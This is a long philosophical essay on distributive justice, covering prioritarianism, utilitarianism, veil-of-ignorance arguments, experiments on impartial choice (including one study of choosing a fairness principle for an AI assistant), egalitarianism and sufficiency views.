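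Defenders of the view also argue from responsibility. Suppose that a storm gives Alda and Bruno each a 50 per cent chance of being struck by lightning at home. Bruno stays in, while Alda goes surfing and raises her chance to 75 per cent. If both are struck and we can treat only one, it seems fair to treat Bruno. Defenders extend this to people who have taken no particular gamble because, they say, adopting an attitude to risk is itself a risky choice.

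The argument from agreement is stronger, because many people never chose their attitude to risk. But it works only if Alda has a real chance of being in the good situation. She might have welcomed a gamble on her future, but if she was born into severe poverty and will probably stay there, nobody has offered her one. The policy gives her less help now in exchange for a benefit she is unlikely to receive.

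The view can also favour people who are better off. If Alda is at 9 and Bruno is at 16, raising Alda by 9 units is worth 1.6 and raising Bruno by 9 is worth 10. At the top of the scale, on this view it is better to raise Alda from 75 to 84 than Bruno from 60 to 69. Both rankings violate the Pigou–Dalton principle. The extra weight depends on people's attitudes to risk as well as on how badly off they are, so the worst-off person gets priority only if she has the right attitude to risk.

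### Are welfare and utility the same after all?

So far we have assumed, with Sen and Weymark, that we can measure welfare without looking at people's preferences between gambles. Several philosophers and economists doubt this, or argue that a utilitarian has to treat the measure of welfare and the measure based on those preferences as the same.

Fleurbaey and Mongin consider a classical utilitarian who already has a measure of welfare and ranks riskless outcomes by its sum. Suppose she extends her ranking to gambles and accepts Harsanyi's premises. By his aggregation theorem, her ranking must also follow a sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. The two sums can rank all riskless outcomes the same way only if each person's welfare and utility are linearly related, so she must accept Bernoulli's hypothesis. If utility were the square root of welfare, for example, the welfare distributions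 (10, 2) and (7, 5) would have equal sums of welfare but unequal sums of utility.

Fleurbaey and Mongin conclude that Sen was wrong to regard the theorem as irrelevant to utilitarianism. Their argument convincingly answers a utilitarian who accepts Harsanyi's premises but keeps her measure of welfare separate from utility. They acknowledge that it does not show that anyone should be a utilitarian. A prioritarian who accepts the same premises can use the same reasoning to conclude that g(w) is the correct von Neumann–Morgenstern utility and that people ought to be cautious about their own welfare.

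Greaves defends Harsanyi more directly, arguing that before decision theory, words like "well-being" did not clearly refer to a single quantity. People could say that one life was better than another, but they had not settled what made one difference in welfare twice as large as another. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate her point with boxes in a warehouse. We may be able to tell which box is bigger by seeing which fits through a door, but "twice the size" could mean twice the height or twice the volume.

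If Greaves is right, Harsanyi suggested a way to make a vague word precise and then showed that utilitarianism is true when we use the word that way. She thinks he did not confuse utility with some other well-defined quantity, and she calls the critique a "semantic storm in a teacup". Broome similarly suggests that we can use gambles to define amounts of welfare where none existed before.

We could define amounts of welfare in other ways, but each needs its own assumptions. We could measure how good a state is by how many years in it would be worth one year in good health, but this assumes that a life's welfare is the sum of the welfare in each year. We could ask how many people's small benefits would be worth one person's large benefit, but this already assumes the utilitarian sum. The measure based on gambles assumes that people should be neutral about risk in welfare, which is what Sen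 and Weymark wanted someone to prove.

McCarthy, in *The Priority View*, argues that this variety is a bigger problem for prioritarians. He contrasts the von Neumann–Morgenstern measure with a "natural" measure based on judgements about which differences in welfare are larger. He cites evidence that the two differ when researchers measure how strongly people prefer one thing to another. The same ranking of outcomes can therefore be utilitarian on one measure and prioritarian on the other. He doubts that we can trust an intuition in favour of moving units of welfare to the worse off when the people who have it, including Parfit, don't notice which units they mean.

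This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats the Pigou–Dalton principle as obvious. But prioritarians can still choose the natural measure, provided they say so. The criticism also affects how we describe our choices more than which choices we should make. Suppose we must choose between giving two people 46 good years each and tossing a coin to decide which of them gets 80 and which gets 20. If each person would rationally prefer a certain 46 years to an even chance of 80 or 20, ex ante Pareto favours giving them 46 each, whether we describe the reason as priority for the shorter life or as a larger total of welfare.

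## What would people choose if they did not know their own position?

Harsanyi had a second argument for adding up welfare, which he gave in 1953 and again in 1955. He asked how someone would rank societies if she did not know who she would be in any of them. Since she might be the richest person or the poorest, she has no reason to favour either, and Harsanyi took her preferences to be moral ones. The philosopher John Rawls used a similar device in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), calling it a choice behind a veil of ignorance, but reached a very different conclusion.

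Chung (2023) explains Rawls's idea that we justify principles of justice by showing that rational people would agree to them in a fair and impartial situation. The veil of ignorance makes the situation impartial by limiting what people know. But we still have to decide how people who know so little should choose, and that determines whether the worst-off get priority.

### Three ways to choose

Suppose three people could live in either of two societies. Their welfare would be (2, 12, 16) in society X and (6, 9, 12) in society Y.

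| | Average (Harsanyi) | Lowest level (Rawls) | Risk-weighted score (Buchak) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X = (2, 12, 16) | 10 | 2 | 6.9 |
| Y = (6, 9, 12) | 9 | 6 | 7.7 |
| Choice | X | Y | Y |

Harsanyi's impartial observer has an equal chance of being each person, with that person's tastes and circumstances. Harsanyi assumes that she knows how much utility each person gets from their life and maximises her expected utility. If utility is the same as welfare, her expected welfare is 10 in X and 9 in Y, so she chooses X. With a fixed number of people, the society with the higher average welfare also has the higher total.

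Rawls hides more from his choosers. According to *Prospect Utilitarianism and the Original Position*, they do not know their class, talents, generation, idea of a good life or attitude to risk, and they cannot estimate the probability of ending up in any position. *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Buchak 2017) explains that Rawls thought they should therefore follow maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. They would then choose Y, where the worst-off person has 6 instead of 2. Rawls later refines maximin into leximin, which also favours Y.

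The table applies Rawls's rule to welfare to keep the comparison simple, but his choosers divide what he calls primary goods, such as rights, opportunities, income and the bases of self-respect. Even if his argument succeeds, it supports giving priority to the people with the fewest of these goods, and the rich man whose migraines have ruined his life may not be one of them.

Lara Buchak's chooser has an equal chance of being each person, as Harsanyi's does, but gives more weight to the worse possibilities. She starts with the welfare she is certain to get and adds each possible improvement. In X, she is certain of 2, has a two-thirds chance of at least 10 more, and has a one-third chance of another 4 on top of that. Harsanyi's observer would multiply each improvement by its probability, p. Buchak's chooser multiplies it by a function of p, called a risk function, which for a cautious person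 might be p²:

X: 2 + (2/3)² × 10 + (1/3)² × 4 = 6.9

Y: 6 + (2/3)² × 3 + (1/3)² × 3 = 7.7

This amounts to giving the worst-off person a weight of 5/9, the middle person 3/9 and the best-off person 1/9, so it is a generalised Gini rule. Buchak calls her view relative prioritarianism because a person's priority depends on how they rank against others. A large enough gain to better-off people can still outweigh a loss to the worst-off. For example, if the middle person in X had 15 instead of 12, X would score 7.9 and Buchak's chooser would prefer it, while Rawls's choosers would still prefer Y.

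### How cautious should the chooser be?

The weakest step in Harsanyi's argument is the one from equal chances to ranking outcomes by average welfare. If the observer dislikes risk in welfare itself, she may prefer Y. For example, if her utility is the square root of welfare, Y has the higher expected utility, 2.97 to 2.96. Harsanyi's defenders can reply, as they do about his aggregation theorem, that we should measure welfare by preferences between gambles. The assumption of equal chances is easier to defend. Buchak adopts it to treat everyone equally, not as an estimate of who the chooser is likely to be.

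Rawls's choosers seem far too cautious. *Choosing Justice* (Frohlich and Oppenheimer, 1992) quotes Hare's objection that Rawls's arguments support only insurance against disaster. We insure our houses because losing one would be a calamity, but we accept some small losses at the bottom in return for large gains elsewhere. Someone who follows maximin must prefer (6, 9, 12) to (5.9, 60, 60), because the worst-off person gets 6 instead of 5.9.

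Rawls can answer that he recommends maximin only under three conditions: the choosers don't know the probabilities, they care little about gains above the minimum they can guarantee, and the other options carry a risk of something much worse. Hare's kind of example fails the last two. But if the numbers measure welfare, it is hard to see why someone would care little about rising from 9 to 12, since that is as large a benefit as rising from 3 to 6. The second condition is more believable for income, because people who already have enough may gain little from more, but a utilitarian can say that too.

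Buchak has to explain why the chooser should be cautious, since she thinks many attitudes to risk are reasonable. She imagines an acquaintance with a painful shoulder, who is equally likely to have a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would relieve a spasm but cause intense pain if the muscle is pulled. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and slightly ease a pulled muscle. You might reasonably choose heat for yourself, but Buchak thinks you should choose ice for him unless you know that he would take the risk. She concludes that when we do not know someone's attitude to risk, we should assume the most cautious reasonable one. If everyone behind the veil has that attitude, they will agree on a rule that favours the worse off.

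One objection is that this builds priority into the premises. Buchak admits that her principle is a moral assumption, but points out that it concerns the risks we take for one person, while her conclusion concerns conflicts between people. This is progress if the shoulder case supports the assumption. But a utilitarian might also choose ice, because intense pain is so much worse than moderate pain. To rule this out, suppose the person's welfare would be 0 with intense pain, 4 with moderate pain, 6 with mild pain and 10 with relief. If a spasm is 50 per cent likely, heat and ice then both have an expected welfare of 5. Someone who uses p² would still apply ice unless a spasm was more than 65 per cent likely. With these numbers, it is much less obvious that choosing heat would be wrong.

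As with the aggregation theorem, a utilitarian cannot use these arguments to derive priority to the worst-off from maximising total welfare, because the choosers who give that priority are not maximising expected welfare.

### Is the veil the right test of fairness?

Harsanyi's observer accepts a one-third chance of 2 because she also has a one-third chance of 16. But the person who has 2 in society X never had a chance of 16, and someone else's good life does not compensate her. Rawls raised this objection, often called the separateness of persons, against utilitarianism. It is a problem for any attempt to settle conflicts between people by asking what risks one person would take.

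Buchak replies that her view distinguishes the two cases, because people may take whatever reasonable risks they like with their own lives, but society must always use the cautious weights when it trades one person's welfare against another's. She thinks this explains a result from the health researcher Eric Nord. His participants gave the worst-off about five times as much weight as the best-off when dividing health benefits, but most of them were much less cautious than that about risks to themselves.

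She also offers a justification that does not involve a gamble. It compares what each person gets with what they would have got under the alternative. Suppose each person has the same rank in both societies. If we choose X, the worst-off person gets 4 less. If we choose Y, the middle person gets 3 less and the best-off person gets 4 less. The total loss is smaller with X, but if we weight the losses by 5, 3 and 1, from worst-off to best-off, the complaints add up to 20 against X and 13 against Y. This is a better answer to the worst-off person than telling her that she might have been someone else. It also makes the veil unnecessary, because we could weigh these complaints while knowing who everyone is.

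Nozick had a different objection to theories that judge a distribution by its pattern. As Frohlich and Oppenheimer explain, he thought fairness depends on how people came to own what they have. If the best-off person in X earned her advantage, someone behind the veil cannot take that into account, though Nozick considers it essential. Rawls excluded such facts because he thought nobody deserves the talents they are born with. Asking people to choose behind the veil cannot settle this dispute, because it is about what they should be allowed to know when they choose.

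### Groups that chose a floor

Experimenters cannot make people forget who they are, but they can ask them to choose a rule before they know how it will affect them. Frohlich and Oppenheimer did this with groups of five students in Canada, the United States and Poland. The students read about four principles and took a test to show that they understood them. This was one of their practice problems, with averages that assume the five income classes are the same size:

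| Distribution | Highest income | Lowest income | Average | Principle that selects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $32,000 | $12,000 | $21,600 | Maximise the average |
| 2 | $28,000 | $13,000 | $20,000 | Maximise the average with a gap of at most $15,000 |
| 3 | $31,000 | $14,000 | $21,200 | Maximise the average with a floor of $14,000 |
| 4 | $21,000 | $15,000 | $18,200 | Maximise the lowest income |

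Each group then discussed the principles, usually for about 25 minutes, and voted by secret ballot. If the vote was unanimous, the chosen principle determined which distributions the experimenters could use to pay the group. In most of the experiments, chance then decided who got which income. In others, the students earned money from a task they knew nothing about when they chose.

Of the 81 groups that chose a principle, 78 per cent chose to maximise average income while guaranteeing a floor. Ten groups chose to maximise the average without a floor, and only one chose to maximise the lowest income. The average floor was between about $10,000 and $11,000 at the North American universities and nearly $20,000 in Warsaw. Many students worried about people going hungry and about weakening the incentive to work. One student wanted to be rich, but without "the feeling that there are people hungry".

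Frohlich and Oppenheimer take these results as evidence against both Rawls and Harsanyi. The results certainly count against Rawls's prediction, and so do other experiments. In two experiments that Teng, Yang and Wang review, only 13.7 per cent and 9 per cent of participants behaved as his rule requires.

The case against Harsanyi is weaker, because he wanted to maximise average utility, and the students could choose to maximise average income but not average utility. For any η between 1 and 2, distribution 3 has the highest total welfare. Applying Buchak's p² rule directly to the incomes also selects distribution 3. A group that wants a $14,000 floor may therefore make the same choice as a utilitarian or a relative prioritarian.

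Diminishing marginal utility does not fully explain the students' choices, since the practice rounds paid only $1 for every $10,000 of income, and a few dollars hardly change what another dollar is worth. Their discussions suggest that they may have been thinking about real societies. Caution does not seem to explain much either. *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice* (Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey, 1987) measured participants' attitudes to risk by the prices they put on lottery tickets. It found only one correlation between these attitudes and support for any principle, and it was weak. People who were more willing to take risks were slightly more supportive of Rawls's principle, the opposite of what we would expect if caution explained the choices.

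A floor also differs from priority for the worst-off. In our example, a floor of 5 favours Y, but a floor of 2 favours X, because both societies meet it and X has the higher average.

### When the veil favours the greater number

Other experiments seem to support utilitarianism. Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, asked people to think about a dilemma from behind the veil before making a moral judgement. One dilemma was whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. Participants first imagined having an equal chance of being any of the six people, so pushing would give them a five in six chance of surviving. Afterwards, they were more likely than a control group to approve of pushing.

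The veil also affected what people did with real money. Marketplace's *Want to be fair?* (2020) describes a choice between giving $200 to a charity that could cure two people of blindness in India or to another that could cure one person in the United States. Participants who had first imagined a two in three chance of being one of the people in India were more likely to choose the Indian charity.

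Huang and colleagues tested whether thinking about probabilities alone could produce the effect. In a dilemma about a self-driving car that could save either its passenger or nine pedestrians, some participants imagined a nine in ten chance of being the passenger. They were less likely to favour saving the pedestrians than people who had imagined an equal chance of being any of the ten people.

Greene, Huang and Bazerman, in *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, argue that their findings support consequentialism, the view that we should judge acts by their results. But the findings do not favour maximising total welfare over giving priority to the worst-off. Suppose everyone on the footbridge or the track has a welfare of 1 if they survive and 0 if they die. Pushing gives (0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) and not pushing gives (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). Utilitarians, prioritarians, Buchak and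 defenders of leximin all rank the outcome with five survivors higher. They disagree only when the people who would gain less are also worse off, which is not the case in these dilemmas.

### Choosing a rule for an AI assistant

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) tested that conflict more directly. They recruited 2,508 people online for a game in which four players harvest trees in separate fields with the help of an AI assistant. Some fields have many more trees than others. Each participant chose whether the assistant should help the most disadvantaged players or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping players who already had the best fields. Some participants chose before learning which field they had, and a control group chose afterwards.

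| Study | What was different | Recruits | Odds ratio for helping the disadvantaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic version | 239 | 9.3 |
| 2 | Larger repeat | 890 | 2.6 |
| 3 | Real-time game | 891 | 2.2 |
| 4 | Participants knew the other players were bots | 253 | 4.5 |
| 5 | Principles had only the labels A and B | 235 | No significant effect |

An odds ratio of 2.6 means that if half of the control group chose to help the disadvantaged, about 72 per cent of those behind the veil would. The figure of 9.3 is very imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.7 to 37.6, so the larger studies give a better estimate of the effect.

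Many participants kept to their choice when it no longer suited them. After the game, the experimenters assigned each person a new field and asked which principle they would choose now. In study 2, some people who had chosen to help the disadvantaged would now have earned more under the other principle. Among them, 66 per cent of those in the veil group repeated their choice, compared with 30 per cent of those in the control group.

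Weidinger and colleagues also asked participants to explain their choices. In study 1, mentioning fairness accounted for 51.2 per cent of the variation in choices behind the veil, while attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5 per cent. This comparison probably overstates the influence of fairness, because people gave their reasons after choosing, and those who had helped the disadvantaged could easily describe that choice as fair. Still, attitudes to risk did little to predict choices in any of the studies, which counts against the view that people behind the veil are only protecting themselves.

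The results do not show that people give extra weight to the welfare of the worst-off. Participants were distributing trees, each worth a small bonus, and may have assumed that the disadvantaged players needed them more. Greene and Baron found that people readily apply intuitions about goods to welfare.

The three sets of experiments look inconsistent mainly because they offered different options. Weidinger and colleagues made people choose between the two extremes, so someone who wanted a guaranteed minimum income had to settle for one of them. Frohlich and Oppenheimer let people combine a minimum income with a high average, and most groups did. The same person could, without contradiction, approve of saving five people instead of one, vote for a minimum income and tell the assistant to help the disadvantaged.

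### Can these choices justify a principle?

Frohlich and Oppenheimer argue that if people with different backgrounds agree on a principle when they cannot tell how it will affect them, their agreement gives the principle some ethical standing. They found that Polish and North American students differed in their aspirations and values, but that these differences did not predict which principle a group chose. This is good evidence that self-interest and upbringing did not decide the outcome. It does not show that the students were right, since impartial people can all make the same mistake.

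The wording of the options may matter too. In Weidinger and colleagues' fifth study, the veil had no significant effect when participants could see charts of how each principle would divide the trees but had no verbal description. If people favour helping the disadvantaged only after reading the word "disadvantaged", we need some other reason to think the description improved their judgement. Weidinger and colleagues accept that their evidence can inform the moral question but cannot settle it.

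Rawls's defenders can also say that no experiment recreates his original position. *Biases in choices about fairness* (2015) notes that he thought extreme caution was rational because the stakes were so high, whereas a £1.50 bonus does not affect anyone's future. Real participants also know their own values and attitudes to risk. But the more the original position differs from anything people can experience, the less we can learn about it by asking them. Defenders of maximin then have to show that it is the rational choice there, and the experiments do not weaken Hare's objection.

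## What separate grounds for priority have been offered?

The arguments from risk and from impartial choice try to derive priority for the worst-off from premises about something else. Many philosophers who accept this priority argue for it more directly, from a view about benefits, claims, fairness, needs or what citizens owe each other. They often agree about what to do but disagree about why, and sometimes about who should come first.

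### Do benefits matter less in better lives?

Parfit takes the weight claim as his starting point. Utility, he says, has "diminishing marginal moral importance".

He models this claim on the diminishing marginal utility of money. If both claims hold, money given to the poor adds more welfare, and that welfare also matters more. But the claim about money has exceptions, such as Sen's example of a disabled person, whereas the claim about welfare is a moral principle and, if true, has no exceptions.

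Parfit explains the view with an analogy. People high on a mountain find it harder to breathe, and would find it just as hard if nobody else existed. In the same way, he thinks, a benefit to a badly off person matters more because her own level is low, whether or not anyone else is better off.

His most persuasive case is a world divided by an ocean that nobody has crossed. Either the people on one side are at 100 and those on the other at 200, or everyone is at 145. Average welfare is higher in the unequal world, at 150, but we may still think the equal one is better. We can't explain this by envy or domination, because neither group knows that the other exists. Parfit's explanation is that gaining 45 units matters more to the outcome when you start at 100 than losing 55 does when you start at 200. (A prioritarian who uses the logarithm agrees, while one who uses the square root very slightly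 prefers the unequal world.)

The main objection is that Parfit gives no deeper reason why welfare should matter less in a better life. A utilitarian can say that pain is equally bad whoever feels it. In *Another Defence of the Priority View*, Parfit (2012) admits that this is plausible and answers with more cases. In one hell, fifteen people each suffer a hundred years of agony. In another, a billion people each suffer one minute. The billion minutes come to about 1,900 years, against 1,500 in the first hell, so a utilitarian must say the second is worse. Parfit thinks the first is clearly worse. Prioritarians can explain this by pointing out that most of its agony falls on people who are already suffering terribly. Egalitarians can't explain it, because there is no inequality within either hell.

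This is a strong argument against summing welfare, but it gives less support to priority. Someone who refuses to add up brief pains across a billion people would also say that the first hell is worse, even if they gave no extra weight to people at low levels of welfare.

### One patient or two

Parfit's view implies that a benefit matters more when the recipient's well-being is low, even when only one person is involved. Otsuka and Voorhoeve argue that this is a mistake in *Why it matters that some are worse off than others* (2009). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a numerical version of their case. Anandi will develop either a severe or a slight impairment, with equal chances, and doctors must treat her before they know which. One treatment helps only with the severe impairment and the other only with the slight one.

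| Treatment | Welfare if severe | Welfare if slight | Expected welfare | Expected square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the severe impairment | 4 | 7 | 5.5 | 2.323 |
| For the slight impairment | 2 | 10 | 6 | 2.288 |

If we care only about Anandi's interests, and welfare is what a prudent person would maximise in expectation, we should choose the treatment for the slight impairment. An ex post prioritarian weights the welfare in each possible outcome before taking expectations. If she does this by taking the square root of welfare, she chooses the other treatment. As in Otsuka's case of an only child, her choice gives Anandi worse prospects although nobody else gains.

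Now suppose there are two patients and no uncertainty. Bernard will have the severe impairment, and treatment would raise him from 2 to 4. Chimwala will have the slight one, and treatment would raise her from 7 to 10. We can treat only one. The square-root prioritarian treats Bernard, because his benefit is worth 0.586 and Chimwala's 0.517.

Otsuka and Voorhoeve also think that we should sometimes give a smaller benefit to a worse-off person in cases like this. They object that the prioritarian does the same calculation for Anandi, with both figures halved because each impairment has a 50 per cent chance. However badly things turn out for Anandi, we can tell her that we gave her the best prospects we could. We can't say that to Bernard if we treat Chimwala, because treating her never had any chance of helping him. In their 2018 chapter *Equality versus Priority*, they conclude that ex post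 prioritarians ignore the unity of a single life by applying to one person a principle that suits a society, the reverse of what utilitarians do.

Parfit replies that when we don't know what someone would want, we may have to be more cautious on her behalf than she would need to be herself. If Anandi is awake and asks for the treatment with better prospects, we should respect her choice. A prioritarian can say this and still believe the other treatment would make the outcome better, because how good the outcome is need not be the only thing that matters.

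Parfit also has a more challenging reply. Suppose Tom is equally likely to be at 10 or at 80, and we can either raise him to 20 if he is at 10 or to 91 if he is at 80. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think that, if we set aside how other people are doing, we may give Tom the larger possible benefit. Now suppose there is also Ted, who will be at 80 if Tom is at 10 and at 10 if Tom is at 80. Our choice would affect Ted in the same way. In this case, they think we should help whoever turns out to be badly off. But Tom's prospects are the same as before. If he ends up at 10 without help, we could again tell him that we gave him the better chance. Parfit asks why that answer should satisfy Tom only when Ted isn't there.

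Otsuka and Voorhoeve can answer that when Ted is there, someone who was already better off got a benefit instead of Tom. This difference is real, but it concerns how Tom fares compared with Ted. Prioritarians and egalitarians disagree about whether such comparisons matter in themselves, so neither side can use this pair of cases to settle the dispute.

Parfit also suggests a hybrid view that gives extra weight to people with low expected welfare as well as to those with low actual welfare. Suppose Jack is 40 and each extra year of life is an equal benefit. One treatment would let him live to 70. A riskier one gives him equal chances of living to 60 or 90, which raises his life expectancy to 75. In another case, Jack and Jill would both live to 70 with the safe treatment. The riskier one would make it equally likely that Jack dies at 60 and Jill at 70, or that Jack dies at 70 and Jill at 90.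 Jack's life expectancy then falls to 65 while Jill's rises to 80. The hybrid view can imply that the risk is justified when only Jack stands to gain or lose, but unjustified when he bears the risk and Jill gets the possible gain.

Otsuka and Voorhoeve regard this as the most plausible form of prioritarianism, but object that it will sometimes override the interests of a single patient. It also can't distinguish a case in which exactly one of two children will be disabled from one in which either both will be disabled or both will be healthy. Each child's prospects and the expected total of weighted welfare may be the same in both cases, but only in the first will a healthy child's interests conflict with a disabled child's.

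Other defenders concede less. Porter (2012), in *In Defence of the Priority View*, argues that priority is itself a plausible response to the fact that people are separate. Segall, in *In defense of priority (and equality)*, thinks prioritarians can escape the objection, but must give up a favourite argument against egalitarians, that making everyone equally badly off benefits nobody. Prioritarians can't comfortably use that argument if their own view can recommend a treatment that worsens the prospects of everyone it affects.

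Some prioritarians restrict the extra weight to conflicts between people. This removes the problem with Anandi, but it also changes the reason for helping Bernard. His low level of welfare now matters because he and Chimwala both have a claim to treatment, so Parfit's original idea that benefits matter more in worse lives no longer explains Bernard's priority by itself.

### Who has the stronger claim?

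Nagel wanted an outcome that we could justify from each person's point of view separately, instead of adding those points of view together. T. M. Scanlon developed a similar idea in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), where he argues that an act is wrong if every principle allowing it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. In his best-known example, Jones is trapped under equipment in a television station and suffering painful electric shocks. To free him, we would have to interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks we should free him at once, however many people are watching, because no viewer has a complaint nearly as serious as his.

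Jones's case is powerful, but it doesn't show that a low level of welfare strengthens a claim, because Jones has more at stake than any single viewer. He could be suffering now but be very happy in his life overall.

Matthew Adler's version, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses people's levels of well-being directly. Each person has a claim to whichever outcome is better for her, and no claim if she is equally well off in both. When only two people's claims conflict, the outcome with the stronger claim is better. Suppose we can move from (10, 2) to (7, 5). The better-off person has a claim against the move, the worse-off person has a claim to it, and each has 3 units at stake. If a person's level affects the strength of her claim at all, the worse-off person's claim must be stronger. The move is therefore an improvement, as the Pigou–Dalton principle requires.

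A utilitarian will object to the "if", because she can accept everything Adler says about claims and add that their strength depends only on how much each person would gain. The larger gain then takes precedence in every conflict between two people. According to the encyclopedia, ranking by total welfare is the only impartial welfare-based ranking that satisfies this condition. Appealing to claims therefore does not by itself lead to priority.

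The reply is that the utilitarian's measure of a claim's strength becomes hard to believe when we imagine explaining it to the person who loses. We would have to tell someone at 2 that we could have raised him to 5, but that his claim was no stronger than that of someone who would still have had 7. This doesn't prove that a person's level of welfare matters, but it makes the question more specific than whether units of welfare have diminishing importance, and many people will find it easier to answer.

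People who accept claims of this kind disagree about what makes them strong. Parfit distinguishes claim prioritarians, who consider only how badly off the claimant is, from claim egalitarians, who also consider how she compares with others. Adler sides with the prioritarians. If strangers' good fortune makes a woman miserable, her own level of welfare already reflects that misery, and he finds it hard to see why their good fortune should strengthen her claim further.

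### Is it unfair to be worse off?

The philosopher Larry Temkin gives the egalitarian answer that it is bad, because unfair, for some people to be worse off than others through no fault of their own. In *Inequality*, he distinguishes this concern from impartiality, which utilitarians accept when they count everyone's interests equally. An impartial person might not care at all how people fare relative to each other.

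Egalitarians also need to value welfare, or they would have no reason to prefer everyone being happy to everyone being equally miserable. With both values, they have a simple argument for the Pigou–Dalton principle. Moving from (10, 2) to (7, 5) reduces inequality and leaves the total unchanged, so it makes the outcome better.

An egalitarian can reproduce a prioritarian's whole ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports a theorem that an impartial ranking by welfare is equivalent to ranking by total welfare minus some measure of inequality, provided the ranking is continuous, satisfies the Pigou–Dalton principle, and counts a gain as an improvement when nobody loses. For the square-root prioritarian, we can measure inequality as the amount of welfare we could give up without making the outcome worse, if we shared the rest equally. The outcome (10, 2) then scores 10.5, which is a total of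 12 minus an inequality of 1.5, and (12, 1) scores 10.0, which is 13 minus 3.0. Adding square roots gives the same order. To choose between the two views, we therefore have to look at their reasons as well as their rankings.

Temkin's best case for comparative fairness involves space travellers who can divert a mineral-rich asteroid to a planet whose people would benefit from it. In one version these people are much better off than everyone else in the universe, and in the other they are much worse off. Their welfare and the size of the benefit are the same in both. Temkin thinks the travellers should be willing to make a larger sacrifice when the people are worse off than everyone else. A prioritarian has to say that the benefit is equally valuable either way, but she can add that when the recipients are the best off, it is a pity the asteroid can't go to someone with lower welfare. That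 may explain part of Temkin's reaction, though it gives the travellers no reason to make a larger sacrifice.

The usual objection to egalitarianism is about levelling down. Suppose some people can see and others are blind. A disaster that blinded everyone would remove this inequality. Egalitarians need not recommend or welcome such a disaster, because they also care about welfare, but they have to say it would make things better in one way. Parfit notes that many people find this absurd, since the blind would gain nothing.

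Temkin replies that the objection relies on the principle that an outcome can't be better in any way unless it is better for someone, and that we should reject this principle. Suppose a woman can conceive a child now whose life would be barely worth living, or wait a few months and conceive a different child who would be happy. Waiting seems better. Yet it isn't better for the first child, who would never exist, and on this principle it isn't better for the second child either, because he would not otherwise exist.

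Temkin's argument defeats the general principle, but critics of levelling down may not need that principle. Parfit accepts that an outcome might be better without being better for anyone, perhaps because wrongdoers get the punishment they deserve, but he can't believe that universal misfortune is an example. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares (1, 1, 5, 5) with (3, 7, 10, 15). The first outcome has a much smaller gap between best and worst, but it is odd to praise it in the name of distributive justice when its worst-off have less. Neither side has found a premise that the other must accept. Parfit calls the levelling-down objection forceful but not decisive, while Otsuka and Voorhoeve think it has no merit because they find it clear that levelling down removes an unfairness.

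Egalitarians must also decide whose lives to compare. Parfit points out that if inequality is bad wherever it occurs, it is bad that Stone Age hunter-gatherers were worse off than we are. O'Brien (2026), in *Why It Matters That Some Are Worse Off Than Those Who Could Have Existed*, discusses a case of Otsuka's in which prioritarians can explain why one outcome seems better and egalitarians apparently cannot. A prioritarian can avoid deciding whose lives to compare, because she only needs to know how each person's own life is going.

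### Needs and having enough

The views discussed so far give priority to people with low welfare, but the first-claim principle concerns the neediest. The philosopher David Wiggins explains what is special about them in *Claims of Need* (1985). In his strictest sense, a person needs something if she will be harmed without it in every realistic and acceptable alternative. Unlike her wants, her needs depend on how the world is rather than on how she thinks about it, so a diabetic needs insulin even if she has never heard of it.

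In *Preference and Urgency* (1975), Scanlon imagines a man who would give up a decent diet to build a monument to his god. Scanlon holds that the man has a weaker claim on our help to build the monument than to get enough to eat, even though he cares more about the monument. David Miller, in *Principles of Social Justice* (1999), connects needs with what people require for a minimally decent life in their society, and holds that members of a community owe it to each other to meet those needs.

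We can put numbers on Parfit's wheelchair example, in which the neediest person is not the worst-off. Suppose a woman who can't walk has a loving family and work she enjoys. Her welfare is 60, and a wheelchair would raise it to 64. A man has good health, a home and enough to eat, but he is lonely and bored. His welfare is 40, and a year of music lessons would raise it to 45. If we can pay for only one, the lessons produce more total welfare. Prioritarianism and leximin also favour the lessons, because the man is worse off and would gain more. Someone who gives priority to need would buy the wheelchair.

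Parfit also distinguishes suffering from being badly off. In his example, Ruth has just climbed a mountain and is in great pain from the freezing wind. Her sense of achievement and the view make up for the pain, and at this moment she is better off than Jane. If we think it more important to relieve Ruth's pain than to give Jane a somewhat larger pleasure, we are not giving priority to the worse off. Parfit had earlier criticised Nagel for speaking as if the people with the most urgent needs were always those whose lives went worst as a whole.

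Scanlon's example suggests a reply to the objection that a need seems less important once we know that meeting it would do less for someone's life. If the wheelchair adds only four units, this objection favours paying for the lessons instead. But we don't take responsibility for everything that makes other people's lives go better by their own standards, and we can't run a hospital or a welfare office by comparing how much people enjoy things. We can agree, though, that people should be able to move around, eat and get medical treatment. This is a good reason for public institutions to put needs first, but it is less convincing for a friend of the lonely man, who knows exactly how much the lessons would mean to him.

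Harry Frankfurt argues in *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987) that what matters is having enough, and that if everyone had enough money, it would not matter that some had more than others. He imagines ten people who each need five units of food or medicine to survive, with only forty units available. If they shared the units equally, all ten would die, but giving five each to eight of them would save those eight. This is a decisive point against always dividing things equally, but it doesn't support giving priority to the worst-off. If one of the ten were so ill that he needed ten units, someone trying to give as many people as possible enough would leave him out.

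Roger Crisp applies the idea to welfare in *Equality, Priority, and Compassion* (2003). He thinks priority comes from compassion, which we feel for the poor but not for rich people who have less than the super-rich. He therefore sets the threshold in his sufficientist rule at the level where compassion stops, and counts benefits to people above it equally.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a prioritarian answer from Nils Holtug. Suppose 100 good years are enough, every year of everyone's life is equally good, and half the population lives for 300 years while the other half lives for 100. If a drug could let everyone live for 200 years instead, that seems better, although total welfare is the same. Crisp could reply that where many people live to 300, dying at 100 is dying young, so 100 years are not enough. But then what counts as enough depends partly on what other people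 have, which is close to the egalitarian view.

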